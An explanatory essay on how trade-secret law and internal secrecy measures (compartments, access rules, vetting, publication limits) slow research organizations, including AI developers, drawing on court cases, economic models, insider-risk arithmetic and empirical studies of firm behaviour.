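# What secrecy costs research organizations from the inside

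## What do research organizations restrict, and how could that slow them down?

Research organizations protect valuable knowledge by limiting who may see it, discuss it or publish it. Companies do this to stay ahead of competitors, and weapons laboratories do it to keep designs from foreign states. AI developers have both reasons. Many of the limits apply to the organization's own researchers, because anyone who knows a secret can pass it on. These limits can also slow the researchers' work.

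In 2015, Apple required its AI teams to lock their offices whenever they left and did not tell them what similar teams inside the company were doing, according to Bloomberg's sources, as reported in AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*. If that account is right, a researcher on one team had no ordinary way to learn whether another team had already solved the same problem, or had tried the obvious approach and failed.

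### Why the law requires some restriction

A *trade secret* is information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. This definition follows the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, as described in *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets* (Searle, 2021), a review for the UK Intellectual Property Office. Recipes, source code and customer lists can all qualify. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date, but it gives no protection against a rival who discovers the same thing independently.

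The duty to take reasonable steps is the part that affects laboratory work, as a court case about printing presses shows. Rockwell Graphic Systems sued a competitor, DEV Industries, and found 100 of its drawings of replacement parts in DEV's possession. DEV's president and another DEV employee had both worked for Rockwell, and a Rockwell guard had caught the other employee taking drawings out of the plant. A district judge still dismissed the case, ruling that Rockwell had guarded the drawings too loosely for them to count as trade secrets. In 1991 a federal appeals court reversed that decision. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces Judge Richard Posner's opinion for the court.

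Rockwell kept its drawings in a vault, admitted only authorized staff with identification, and required its 200 engineers to sign confidentiality agreements and sign out each drawing. But it also let engineers and outside machine shops make copies, and it did not insist that the shops return theirs, so tens of thousands of copies were in circulation. Posner explained that precautions matter in court because they make it more likely that a rival who has the information stole it. They also suggest that the secret is valuable, since a firm that spends almost nothing on guarding its drawings probably does not value them much.

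But precautions cost money and take time, which Posner also considered. If Rockwell had forbidden all copying, a team of engineers would have had to pass a single drawing around or work in one room, "huddled over the drawing", and the machine shops could hardly have made the parts. He concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security". The court held only that a reasonable jury could find that Rockwell had done enough. The legal minimum is therefore some restriction, but much less than the most a firm could devise.

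However, companies have an incentive to restrict more. A company has a stronger case if it can prove that its staff understood its protective procedures well, according to strategy+business' *Listen, Do You Want to Know a Secret?*, a summary of management research from 2015. Restricting too much carries little legal risk. DEV complained that Rockwell had put confidentiality notices on harmless assembly drawings as well as on the valuable ones, and Posner answered that a firm forfeits nothing by claiming too much. He saw several innocent reasons for doing so, including "the sheer economy of a uniform policy". Stamping every page takes less work than judging each one, but researchers must then treat harmless pages like valuable ones.

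Emails from Theranos, the blood-testing start-up whose founder Elizabeth Holmes was later convicted of fraud, show how the company turned trade secret law into daily rules. In the exchange *trade secret policy*, Doyle and Holmes (2012) planned a document for team leads on "extra confidentiality procedures (even inside a given team)" for methods that the company would not patent. Doyle's draft about three weeks later, *Trade secret policy reminder* (2012), explained the law in two paragraphs, then listed key cards, locked cabinets, restricted databases and separate confidentiality agreements for sensitive projects as "the steps we feel are reasonable".

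### The tools

The management scholar Julia Porter Liebeskind catalogued the methods organizations use to keep secrets in two articles, published in 1996 and 1997. *Keeping Organizational Secrets* (1997) sorts them into rules, compensation schemes and structural isolation, and concludes that keeping secrets this way is "both difficult and costly".

*Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), a study of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, follows the management researcher David Hannah in dividing secrecy rules into two kinds. An *access restriction* governs who may enter a place, open a file or join a discussion. In stricter examples from Liebeskind's 1996 article, a firm can confine an employee to one part of its premises and require them to talk to some colleagues but not others. A *handling procedure* governs what people with access may do with the information and how they must mark, encrypt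 or log it. At HP Labs, one software project used special tags to record who had received sensitive source code.

Structural isolation is close to what security staff call *compartmentalization*, the division of people, information and systems so that each person can reach only one part of the whole. It usually goes with *need-to-know*, the rule that people get information only if their own task requires it. Companies can also compartmentalize by country. According to research reviewed in *Knowledge protection in firms*, multinational companies often give laboratories in places with weak intellectual-property law tasks whose results are fully valuable only when combined with work done elsewhere. A thief who copied everything in such a laboratory would still lack the other work.

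Compensation schemes reduce people's wish to leave. Liebeskind's list includes share ownership, staggered promotions, deferred stock options and pensions that vest late, all of which make leaving expensive. Contracts can also bar people from working for a competitor, which makes their knowledge worth less elsewhere.

High-security research also uses *publication limits*, which are rules that delay the release of results, require review first, or forbid it, and *vetting*, which is checking a person's background before they get access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, includes both in a framework of five insight security levels (ISLs). ISL1 should stop amateur attackers, and ISL5 might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The framework introduces need-to-know sharing at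 ISL2, formal compartments and the screening of new hires at ISL3, and publication reviews and strict rules on foreign travel at ISL4. It describes what protection would require and does not report what AI companies do now.

How much such tools disrupt daily work depends on what they protect. *Model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are a file that a company can lock on a few servers. An *algorithmic insight*, a technique or design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build, is also in documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect security to conflict more sharply with productivity for insights than for weights. To keep an insight from spreading, an organization has to restrict the conversations through which researchers do much of their work.

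Nearly all of these tools target the *insider*, a person with authorized access who leaks on purpose, under pressure or through carelessness. strategy+business cites a 2010 review of almost 400 trade-secret lawsuits in US federal courts, in which the wrongdoer was an employee or business partner in more than 85 percent of cases. That share probably overstates the role of insiders, since a firm can sue a former engineer much more easily than an anonymous hacker, but it helps explain why firms direct so many rules at their own staff.

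### Where the costs could arise

Restrictions can cost the organization that imposes them in at least six ways.

- *Waiting for permission.* Security protocols at HP Labs sometimes slowed new product development, and the staff there mentioned delay more often than lost creativity, *Knowledge protection in firms* reports.
- *Duplicated work.* The knowledge that a method does not work can be a trade secret too, as Doyle reminded the team leads at Theranos. If one team locks away its failures, the next team is free to repeat them.
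- *Errors that nobody else can catch.* The people who ran Theranos's machines did not know what the engineers were doing to fix them, according to IPWatchdog's *The Dark Side of Secrecy* (2019).
- *Ideas never combined.* Holmes had the functional teams report to her separately, even when they worked on one project, and edited their progress reports before passing problems on to other team heads, as Right Attitudes (2021) recounts from John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*. Two findings could meet only if she saw that they belonged together.
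- *Weaker hiring.* "The really strong people don't want to go into a closed environment," the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said of Apple, in a Bloomberg report that 9to5Mac (2015) quoted.
- *Direct spending.* Somebody has to pay for Rockwell's vault and guards, or for the radio-shielded rooms that RAND lists at ISL4.

A security rule that adds a month to a project protects an organization's lead over its rivals from theft, but it also shortens that lead by a month. This delay matters because firms value *lead time*, which is how long they stay ahead of rivals working on the same thing, as highly as secrecy. *Knowledge protection in firms* cites a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories in which secrecy and lead time were the two means of profiting from research that firms stressed most, ahead of patents.

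Theranos illustrates several of these mechanisms but is poor evidence of how much harm they normally do. Its technology did not work as advertised, and silos helped to hide that. Trade secrecy made the company's opacity "easy to defend", as Fortune (2018) put it. An honest laboratory with the same rules would at least want to find its errors. The iPhone 4 may be a better example. Its antenna lost signal when people held the phone in a certain way, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2010 that secrecy had kept the phone from the real-world testing that would have exposed the fault. But the evidence is contested. Xconomy's *Was ‘Antennagate’ a Side Effect of Apple’s Secrecy Culture?* (2010) notes that Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, called a related Bloomberg story "a total crock".

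### Costs inside and costs outside

All six harms fall on the organization that keeps the secret. Outsiders are harmed separately because they never see the results. Searle describes this as the standard economic objection to trade secrets, which is that knowledge stops flowing between firms, workers find it harder to change jobs, and later inventors have less to build on. The organization itself may not mind. If the outsiders are competitors, it wants to keep them from knowing, and if the secret is a weapon design, nearly everyone is better off when outsiders don't have it.

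Restricting publication can harm both outside scientists and the organization itself. By October 2015, AppleInsider noted, Apple had published no AI research papers, while researchers at Google and other rivals published regularly. Scientists elsewhere missed whatever they would have learned from Apple's papers, and Apple reportedly lost recruits who wanted to remain part of the scientific community.

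Some of the strongest economic studies of trade secrets compare places before and after a change in the law. In work of this kind, the economist Ivan Png found that stronger legal protection goes with more spending on research. This bears on whether trade-secret law encourages innovation overall, but it leaves open whether internal compartments slow down the people inside them. A statute changes what a firm can do after a theft, but it doesn't necessarily change who may talk to whom within the firm. Stronger law might even let a firm relax its internal rules.

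### Why the internal costs are hard to measure

A finance department can add up only one of the six costs, the spending on guards, vaults and screening. The hours that engineers spend waiting for access are counted in the project's general running time. Budgets will therefore tend to understate what secrecy costs, and it's impossible to tell from them by how much.

Outside researchers have trouble studying secrecy inside organizations. Searle observes that firms hesitate even to admit that they hold trade secrets, so surveys get low response rates and rely on what companies choose to report. Interviews give more detail but cover very few people. *Knowledge protection in firms* states that "very little is known about how secrecy is implemented in practice". Its own setting suggests a selection bias, because HP Labs let academics question its staff about security and also left many security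 decisions to those staff. Stricter organizations are presumably less welcoming to researchers. They tend to become known through leaks, lawsuits and scandals, as Theranos did, and those cases are not a representative sample either.

Written policies don't reliably show what employees do. Beedie School of Business' *The hazards of Confidential Information rules in the workplace* (2015) reports that employees at two high-tech organizations sometimes bent or broke confidentiality rules that got in the way of their jobs. A rule that everyone ignores does little to slow work or protect information, but an outsider couldn't tell from the handbook that it was being ignored.

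Comparing open organizations with closed ones can hide how much secrecy slows research, because firms guard most closely what they think is most valuable. A secretive laboratory may outperform an open one because it started with better ideas, even if its rules slowed it down.

Discoveries that secrecy prevents are hard to count because they leave no record, whereas theft often does. When Waymo, the self-driving-car company that grew out of Google, sued Uber in 2017, it accused an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, of taking more than 14,000 documents, or 9.7 gigabytes. Google's default had been to share almost everything with its staff. Nobody can list the inventions that this openness made possible, or those that a stricter rule would have prevented, so a manager weighing the risk of theft against the risk of lost inventions has to guess at the latter.

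An organization that cannot measure how much a security measure slows its research can still ask what the *break-even slowdown* is, meaning the loss of research speed at which the measure does as much harm as the theft it should prevent. If a compartment would have to halve a team's speed to do as much harm as a leak, rough evidence is enough to justify it, but interviews and anecdotes cannot show whether it is justified if a two percent loss would do that much harm.

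## How should an organization choose between sharing and protecting?

When a manager tells one more colleague about a new method, the colleague may improve it but may also take it to a competitor. Economists have built several models of this trade-off. The models identify which facts should push a laboratory towards openness or secrecy, but they can't determine how much a particular laboratory should share.

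### How competition changes the choice

In *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing* (2001), the economist Thomas Rønde analyzes a firm whose trade secrets have weak legal protection, so a rival can get them by hiring its employees. The firm produces more efficiently when more employees share its secrets, but more people can then take them to a rival. The firm can therefore earn more by telling fewer employees, even though it works less efficiently. Restricting access helps most when it reduces efficiency only slightly and when competition in the market is neither very tough nor very weak.

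An example with made-up numbers shows one likely reason for the result about competition. Suppose a firm earns $10 million as long as no other firm knows a certain process, and a rival wants to hire an engineer who knows it.

- If competition is very tough, two firms with the process would undercut each other until each earned $1 million. The rival will offer the engineer at most $1 million, and the firm, which would lose $9 million, will gladly match that.
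- If competition is very weak, perhaps because the firms sell to different customers, each might earn $9 million with the process. The firm lets the engineer go and loses $1 million.
- If competition is moderate, each might earn $5 million. The rival will bid up to $5 million, and the firm must either pay that much or lose that much.

The engineer's knowledge costs the firm $1 million at either extreme and $5 million in the middle. Each additional employee who knows the whole process is one more person the rival can approach, so a firm facing moderate competition gains the most from telling fewer people. This reasoning assumes that the rival won't pay more than it can earn from the secret. A foreign state that wants a weapon design has no such limit, so tough competition doesn't protect a weapons laboratory in the same way.

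Rønde also finds that a firm that wants to share less profits more from giving employees different information than from giving some employees more than others. If one engineer knows both steps of a process and a colleague knows only one, the first engineer can take everything, but neither can if each knows a different step. *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (Rajan and Zingales, 2000) quotes a historian who says the watchmaker Abraham-Louis Breguet proposed something similar for mass-producing watches, dividing the process so that no worker could work out the whole technique.

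### Who could leave with whom

The economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales ask how a founder can let employees work with a valuable idea without losing it to them. The danger is common. They cite a finding that people who had copied or modified an idea from their previous job founded 71 percent of the firms in the Inc. 500, a list of young, fast-growing companies.

Their main example is a small-town watchmaker who has two employees, Ram and Pietro, and a better technique than anyone else. Each person using the watchmaker's technique produces 1 unit, and each person using a stolen version produces 0.75. The town has room for only one workshop, so whoever can produce more drives the other out.

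Suppose first that both employees deal directly with the watchmaker and never with each other. Both can steal the technique, but neither gains by it, because a thief working alone would produce 0.75 and the watchmaker alone would produce 1. Now suppose the watchmaker tries to be more careful by showing the technique only to Pietro, who supervises Ram. Ram has learned to work only with Pietro, so he follows if Pietro leaves. Together they produce 1.5 and beat the watchmaker. Pietro pays Ram 0.375 and keeps 1.125, whereas he would have earned 0.75 by staying. The technique is less safe even though fewer people have seen it, because its safety in this example depends on whether the people who know it could take a working team with them.

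The flat workshop has a drawback too. Employees who depend entirely on the watchmaker have little bargaining power, and each keeps only half of what he produces. Over two periods of work that comes to 1 unit, so an employee who needs 1.01 units of effort to learn the job won't learn it. The watchmaker can offer employees a chance to own the business one day, but must then hire few enough people that ownership seems attainable. Rajan and Zingales suggest this explains why law and consulting partnerships are flat and what limits their size.

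Alternatively, the watchmaker can grow slowly. She hires Pietro alone, waits until he has invested in skills useful only in her workshop, and then puts Ram under him. In the example, this works if a stolen version of the technique is less than half as productive as the original. If every employee must know the idea to be useful, as with some software code, the founder can safely hire only one person at first. Protecting the idea then slows the firm's growth, a loss that does not appear in any security budget.

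Rajan and Zingales find some support for this in the American computer industry. Firms along Route 128 in Massachusetts tended to be larger than those in Silicon Valley, and their staff changed employers less often. Massachusetts enforced contracts that barred employees from joining competitors, while California traditionally did not. The two regions differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. In a broader study of 15 European countries, Rajan, Zingales and a colleague found that firms that rely on ideas and other intangible assets were larger, relative to other firms, in countries with more efficient courts.

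### When the law is too weak or too strong

Weak legal protection can also distort a firm's choice of what to make itself and what to buy. Ponzetto (2014), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Efficient Firm Organization*, gives the example of New Balance, an American shoe company that had outsourced some production to Horace Chang's factory in China. In 1999 Chang quadrupled production without permission and sold the extra shoes. He kept selling after New Balance ended the relationship, which cost the company an estimated $10 million. A Beijing court eventually awarded it $40,000.

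In Ponzetto's model, a firm without good legal protection has two poor options. It can leave the work with an outside supplier and risk the supplier bypassing it, or bring the work in-house, where the supplier has less reason to keep costs down. Because Apple can enforce its patents, trademarks and trade secrets, it can leave manufacturing to Foxconn, which also works for Apple's competitors. Ponzetto writes about supply chains, but a laboratory that builds its own instruments because it doesn't trust a contractor also accepts a weaker incentive to keep costs down.

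Firms can also pay higher wages to prevent employees from stealing secrets. In a model by Klein (2023), the size of this premium depends on how much a firm must expose its staff to secrets and how well the law protects the firm.

Stronger legal protection can hurt even the employer. Motta and Rønde (2002), in *Trade secret laws, labor mobility, and innovations*, examine contracts that forbid a researcher to join a competitor. When the researcher's own contribution is crucial, such a contract lowers both effort and profits. A researcher who is free to leave can force the firm to reward success, and so has a reason to work hard. There is some evidence for a related effect. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* compares American inventors before and after state laws changed in employers' favor, using unaffected inventors as a control group, and finds that innovation suffered. The most likely explanation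 it offers is that inventors had less to gain from showing other employers how good they were.

### The arithmetic of insiders

The employees in these models leave when it pays them to. An organization that also worries about spies, blackmail and carelessness can start from a simpler calculation. Let p be the chance that any one person turns out to be an insider over some period. The chance that this person does not is 1 − p. If people are independent of each other, the chance that none of n people is an insider is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is

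1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person has a 0.5 percent chance of being dishonest (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), the chance that at least one person is dishonest is about 9.5 percent in a group of 20, 63 percent in a group of 200 and 99 percent in a group of 1,000. A large organization should therefore expect to employ someone dishonest, even if nearly everyone there is honest.

Compartments can limit how much an insider leaks. In a fully open laboratory of 100 people, all 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2) can talk to each other, and one insider who leaks everything within reach is enough to lose all the secrets. If each person independently has a 0.5 percent chance of being such an insider, the chance of losing all the secrets is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39 percent.

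If the laboratory is split into ten sealed teams of ten, each holding a tenth of the secrets, each team has 45 pairs. That leaves 450 pairs in total, 91 percent fewer than before. A team loses its secrets only if at least one of its ten members is an insider, and the chance of that is 4.9 percent. The expected share of secrets leaked is therefore also 4.9 percent. The chance of any leak is still 39 percent, because the same 100 people work there, but the typical leak is a tenth of the size.

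| Arrangement | Pairs who can talk | Expected share of secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|
| One team of 100 | 4,950 | 39% |
| Two teams of 50 | 2,450 | 22% |
| Five teams of 20 | 950 | 9.5% |
| Ten teams of 10 | 450 | 4.9% |
| Twenty teams of 5 | 200 | 2.5% |

If every pair of people were equally valuable, the best choice would be either to open the whole laboratory or to have everyone work alone, never to form teams of intermediate size. Each one-person increase in team size adds the same number of contacts across the laboratory but slightly less risk than the previous increase, because a larger team is more likely to contain an insider already. Real laboratories choose neither extreme, which suggests that the example leaves out something important.

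### Where the example breaks down

Two people working on the same problem usually have more to tell each other than two people chosen at random. If a pair inside a team is worth ten times as much as a pair that crosses teams, the ten sealed teams lose half the value of all contacts rather than 91 percent. If it is worth 40 times as much, they lose a fifth. A laboratory that draws its team boundaries well can get most of the protection with a modest loss. But it has to know in advance which conversations will matter, which is often unclear in research.

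Insiders don't always act independently either. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild Semiconductor together to found Intel, and took other employees with them. Such groups make compartments less useful. Suppose that the 100 researchers consist of 50 pairs of close associates who sit in different teams, and that the members of a pair leak together or not at all. Each person's risk of leaking is still 0.5 percent. The open laboratory's expected loss falls from 39 to 22 percent, because both members of a pair take the same secrets. The sealed laboratory's expected loss stays at 4.9 percent, because each member takes a different team's secrets. Sealing the teams now reduces the expected loss to between a fifth and a quarter of the open laboratory's, rather than to an eighth.

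A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to combine the teams' results, and that person can leak everything. Noyce was Fairchild's general manager and Moore its head of research, so they had the widest access of anyone there. Shortly before they left, a scientist in Moore's department discovered a technique for making memory chips that became important to Intel's plans. *A Theory of Trade Secrets in Firms* (Zabojnik, 2002) models this by assuming that managers know the secrets of their own level and every level below.

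Adding one director with full access and the usual 0.5 percent risk raises the sealed laboratory's expected loss only from 4.9 to 5.4 percent. But a thief who learns who the director is will concentrate on that person. If this raises the director's risk to 10 percent, the expected loss is 14 percent, most of it from the director. Sharing the job among the ten team heads doesn't solve the problem. If they meet regularly and tell each other everything, the expected loss is about 9 percent, nearly twice as high as with fully sealed teams. The meeting also restores only 45 pairs, though these may be worth more than hundreds of others.

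*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) studies a criminal group whose members cooperate better when they hold information about each other, but police who capture one member can find everyone that member knows about. If all members are about equally likely to be caught, the best structure is either no sharing or separate pairs. If their risks differ enough, the riskier members should confide in the one or two people least likely to be caught. In an example with four members, two of whom have a 25 percent chance of capture, separate pairs are best until the other two members' chance exceeds 7/16, or about 44 percent. Above that, everyone should confide in the safer two. Baccara and Bar-Isaac suggest that the same reasoning applies to firms that fear losing well-informed staff to rivals. For a laboratory, it implies that vetting should be strictest for the few people who know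 the work of several teams.

Finally, sealed teams may discover the same thing separately, which wastes work and weakens the protection. A secret that two teams hold leaks if either has an insider, so the risk of a leak rises from 4.9 to 9.5 percent. If all ten teams find it, the risk returns to 39 percent.

With these corrections, sealed teams usually still leak less than an open laboratory. They are worth having if they slow the work by less than the break-even amount, but counting insiders can't establish whether they do.

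### Predictions that evidence can check

*Knowledge protection in firms* describes three situations in which we would expect organizations to restrict knowledge less if they respond to this trade-off. Evidence that they do would suggest that managers value internal sharing, but it wouldn't show that they allow the right amount of it.

Restrictions should be lighter when an organization trusts its staff. In the 100-person laboratory, halving each person's risk to 0.25 percent lowers the expected loss to 22 percent. Dividing the laboratory into two sealed teams would lower it by as much, but would cut off conversation between them. Trust can rest on the fear of being caught as well as on good character. Google was open with its employees, but it traced leaks and fired those responsible. It may be hard to tell from surveys whether distrust leads to restrictions, because strict rules can also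 make employees less loyal.

Internal restrictions should also fall when the law protects secrets better, since a firm that can sue a thief has less need to withhold information from its own engineers. This prediction is easier to test because American states changed their laws at different times, and individual firms had little influence over the timing. *Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms* uses those changes and reports a result in the predicted direction. The effect should be much weaker where the main threat is a foreign intelligence service, which has little to fear from a civil lawsuit.

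Restrictions should be lighter when information is more useful to colleagues than to thieves. Researchers can test this prediction by comparing how one organization treats different kinds of information, since the staff and the law stay the same. A client list, for example, may be very valuable to a competitor but of little use to most engineers, so a firm should restrict access to it even if it shares its technical work freely. The prediction is least helpful for a laboratory's best ideas. A technique that halves the cost of training an AI model is extremely useful both to the developer's other teams and to any rival that steals it, so the developer has strong reasons to share it and strong reasons to restrict it.

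## Do companies share less internally because they fear leaks?

Companies probably do share less internally because they fear leaks, although the best evidence concerns business records rather than research. It comes from tests of whether companies restrict information less when the law protects their secrets better. A survey of research laboratories offers weaker support, but a study of drug companies suggests that some kinds of collaboration may make secrets safer.

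### What companies did when the law changed

The *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985) is a model law, which has no force until a state legislature passes it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws proposed it in 1979 and amended it in 1985. West Virginia adopted a version in 1986 and Texas in 2013, which left only New York and Massachusetts without one, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Adopts Version of Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (2013).

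The accounting researchers Ionela Andreicovici, Sara Bormann and Katharina Hombach used these differences in timing in *Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms* (2025). They measured internal sharing by the percentage of a firm's sites that its *enterprise management system* covers. This software keeps records such as orders, stock and accounts in one place, so a manager at one site can see what is happening at another. Wider coverage also makes theft easier, because a dishonest employee at one site may be able to reach records from many others.

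Staggered adoption lets researchers compare how firms change after their state passes the law with how similar firms change over the same period in a state that has not yet passed it. Comparing only states with and without the law would mix its effect with differences in their industries and courts, and following only one state's firms over time would mix it with the general spread of business software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms go from connecting 40 percent of their sites to connecting 50 percent after their state passes the law, while similar firms in a state that has not yet passed it go from 40 to 46 percent. The estimated effect of the law is 4 percentage points, the difference between a rise of 10 and a rise of 6. This is correct only if firms in both states would have connected sites at the same pace without the law. Because the states acted in different years, researchers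 can repeat the comparison many times, and no single recession or software release can explain the whole result.

Andreicovici and colleagues found that firms connected more of their sites once the Act protected them. The increase was larger among firms that stood to lose more if competitors learned their secrets, as we would expect if fear of leaks had been holding them back. It was smaller among firms that gained more from coordinating their sites, probably because they had already connected many of them despite the risk.

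### What it cost to leave sites unconnected

Andreicovici and colleagues report that the extra connections improved managers' information about their own firm and the firm's decisions. Before the law changed, then, protecting themselves had led these firms to make worse decisions than they could have made.

The firms may still have been right to be cautious under the old law. Suppose that connecting a site would improve a firm's decisions by $50,000 a year, but that under the old law the firm would expect to lose $60,000 a year from additional leaks. Leaving the site unconnected costs the firm $50,000 a year in worse decisions but leaves it $10,000 better off overall. If the new law lowers the expected loss to $40,000, the firm gains $10,000 a year by connecting the site.

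If firms judge the risk correctly, the sites they connect only after the law changes are those where the benefit of connecting falls between the old expected loss and the new one. The comparison therefore measures benefits that firms had good reason to forgo. It is much less suited to detecting excessive caution, because a firm that greatly overestimated the danger might leave its sites unconnected under either law, and the comparison would leave out the benefits it gave up.

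Firms with a lot to gain from coordination responded less to the stronger law, and the same may be true of research laboratories. If researchers in different teams have much to tell each other, a sensible laboratory will let them talk even when the law is weak, so strengthening the law will change little. The average firm's response may therefore overstate how much fear of theft limits sharing in such a laboratory. But a laboratory's ideas may also be worth more to a thief than a typical firm's records, which would make the laboratory more cautious.

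### Why the result may not carry over to research

Enterprise systems mostly hold information that managers use. A failed experiment or a half-formed idea rarely appears in accounts or stock records, and two researchers can discuss either over lunch whether or not their sites use the same software. The result makes it more plausible that companies also limit conversations between researchers when leaks are dangerous, but it is not direct evidence.

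The law may also have affected firms in other ways. *Safeguarding Secrets, Shaping Acquisitions* (2025), which uses the same staggered adoption, finds that stronger protection made acquisitions more likely. A company that buys another may put the new sites on its own system simply to run them more efficiently. Ivan Png found that stronger protection also goes with more spending on research, and a growing firm may replace its software for reasons unrelated to leaks. The firms with the most to lose responded most strongly, which is some evidence that fear of leaks mattered, but it isn't conclusive because those firms also had the most to gain from the law in other ways.

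States also passed different versions of the law. Snell & Wilmer's *Anything but Uniform* (2015) quotes a New Jersey legislative statement that 46 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the Act, many of them with modifications. Crowell & Moring notes that Texas included financial information and lists of customers and suppliers in its definition of a trade secret. Enterprise systems hold these kinds of records, so firms in Texas may have had more reason to connect their sites than firms in states that kept the original wording, and an average over all the states would not show such differences.

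Even if stronger trade secret law leads companies to share more internally, it can harm research in other ways. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* finds that innovation suffered after the legal changes it examines, apparently in part because firms moved from patents, which publish an invention, to trade secrets, which hide it.

### Do researchers have less contact with colleagues in leaky industries?

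Evidence about laboratories themselves comes from Carnegie Mellon University's 1994 survey of managers at American industrial laboratories, in which firms stressed secrecy and lead time ahead of patents. *Knowledge integration in the shadow of tacit spillovers* (Venturini, Ceccagnoli and van Zeebroeck, 2019) uses answers from 1,238 laboratories to examine whether researchers have less contact with the rest of their company in industries where knowledge often leaks to competitors. Such contact can lead to leaks because a salesperson who has learned from researchers can take that knowledge to a new employer, and a researcher who knows the sales plans can accidentally reveal them at a conference.

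They measured contact mainly in two ways. The first was whether a laboratory had used project teams with members from several departments in the previous three years, and 84 percent had. The second was how often its researchers talked face to face with colleagues in production and in marketing or sales. They scored contact with each group from 0 (never or rarely) to 4 (daily), for a total between 0 and 8.

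Leakage was harder to measure, because a laboratory rarely knows what its competitors have learned about it. In the survey, laboratories rated how important various sources were for learning about competitors' research. Venturini and colleagues used the average answer from the other laboratories in an industry to estimate how much each laboratory was likely to leak. If most makers of medical instruments learn a lot by hiring each other's engineers, any one of them probably leaks a lot that way too.

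They separated leaks through people from leaks through documents and products. Leaks through people included informal conversations, newly hired technical staff, conferences, trade associations and joint projects. Leaks through documents and products included patents, publications, licensed technology and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works).

Where more knowledge leaked through people, laboratories were significantly less likely to use mixed teams, and their researchers had less contact with other departments. The effect was larger in industries where competitors tended to hear of projects early. Leaks through documents and products had no such effect. This supports the explanation that firms fear leaks, because a competitor can read a patent or dismantle a product no matter who talks to whom inside the company. Knowledge flowing to universities and other institutions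 that don't compete with the firm also made no difference.

Laboratories in leaky industries reduced contact with their own colleagues, but not their use of outside sources of knowledge. Venturini and colleagues conclude that firms may give up some innovation to keep more of the profit from it. But more than four in five laboratories used mixed teams, so fear of leaks can't have stopped most firms from forming them.

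They retell a case from the management scholars Steven Wheelwright and Kim Clark that shows what a company can lose without such contact. A company called MEI developed a heart monitor for premature babies. Its design engineers had little contact with its manufacturing engineers and left talking to customers to the marketing staff. The monitor had many features that customers liked but lacked some important ones, and problems with its wheels, cart and hard-to-read display led to delays and rework. Secrecy didn't cause these mistakes, but rules that keep departments apart could lead to similar ones.

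The survey recorded each laboratory only once, so it can't show that any firm reduced contact after leaks became more common. Industries where engineers gossip and change jobs often may also differ in other ways, such as making simpler products that need less coordination. Venturini and colleagues adjusted for many characteristics of laboratories, firms and industries, including how well patents and secrecy work, but they couldn't adjust for characteristics the survey didn't cover. Reverse causation is less of a worry. If contact within companies caused the leaks, the industries with the most contact would leak the most, and the survey shows the opposite.

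### Is sharing worth less where secrecy matters more?

Lee and Walsh (2011), in *Intra-Organizational Integration and Innovation*, used 1,122 responses to the same survey to study the effects of contact between departments. They counted how many of four methods each firm used to connect its researchers with other departments: rotating staff, mixed project teams, interdepartmental committees, and computer networks with e-mail or discussion boards, which only half of the laboratories had in 1994. Firms used an average of 2.6 of these methods.

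They also measured success in two ways. Managers rated from 1 to 5 how often their firm had introduced new products compared with others in its industry, and patent records showed how many patents each laboratory received from 1991 to 1994. Firms that used more of the methods did better on both measures. On the managers' ratings, the benefit was greater for firms active in several industries, which suggests that separation does more harm in a large and varied organization.

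In industries that rely heavily on secrecy, additional methods of internal contact raised managers' ratings of their firm's innovation by less than in other industries. The effect on patents was also smaller, but that difference was not statistically significant. Neither measure is very good. About 58 percent of managers rated their firm above average, and the correlation between ratings and patents was only 0.14, so the two can hardly both be accurate measures of innovation. Contact and innovation may also be linked because successful firms have more money for committees and staff rotation. Lee and Walsh partly addressed this by counting only patents from 1994, after the period the survey covered, and the benefit of contact was then even stronger.

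Lee and Walsh offer two explanations for the weaker benefit, with very different implications for a manager:

- Researchers may attend the committee meetings but say little, because they worry that the sales staff will pass on what they hear. The firm then pays for the meetings and gets few new ideas from them, which is an internal cost of secrecy.
- Researchers may speak freely, and the information may then reach competitors. In that case sharing works as it should inside the firm, but part of the benefit goes to others.

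The survey ratings can't show whether a firm's own research slowed or a competitor caught up, because managers compared their firm with its competitors. A leak that helped a competitor catch up would lower the firm's rating even if its own research had not slowed.

One result seems to conflict with the findings of Venturini and colleagues, though both could be right. Firms in industries that rely on secrecy used about as many methods as other firms, 2.65 on average compared with 2.60, while we might expect them to use fewer if fear of leaks discourages contact. Lee and Walsh classified an industry as relying on secrecy if its laboratories said that secrecy had effectively protected, on average, more than half of their product innovations. The share was about 70 percent in one group of chemical industries and 33 percent in printing and publishing. A high share means that secrets matter and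 that firms manage to keep them. Such firms may have less reason to separate their departments than firms whose secrets constantly leak.

Some companies in these industries do separate their staff strictly. Lee and Walsh cite Thomas', an American brand of English muffins, which divided its production process so that most production staff knew only their own part. Seven people needed to know the whole process, so the company still depended on the law to keep them from revealing it. It had to take legal action when one of them tried to leave for a competitor, Hostess.

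### Can collaboration keep secrets safe?

Research by the management scholars Francisco Polidoro, Curba Morris Lampert and Minyoung Kim (2022) suggests that more sharing inside a company doesn't always mean more leakage, although the argument so far has assumed it does. UT Austin News' *Companies that Work with Universities Can Protect Proprietary Secrets* describes their study of 157 pharmaceutical companies that introduced a new drug between 1980 and 2004. The scholars used patents, which list inventors and their locations, to measure how much each company's inventors worked together. They then counted the scientific papers each company had written with university researchers.

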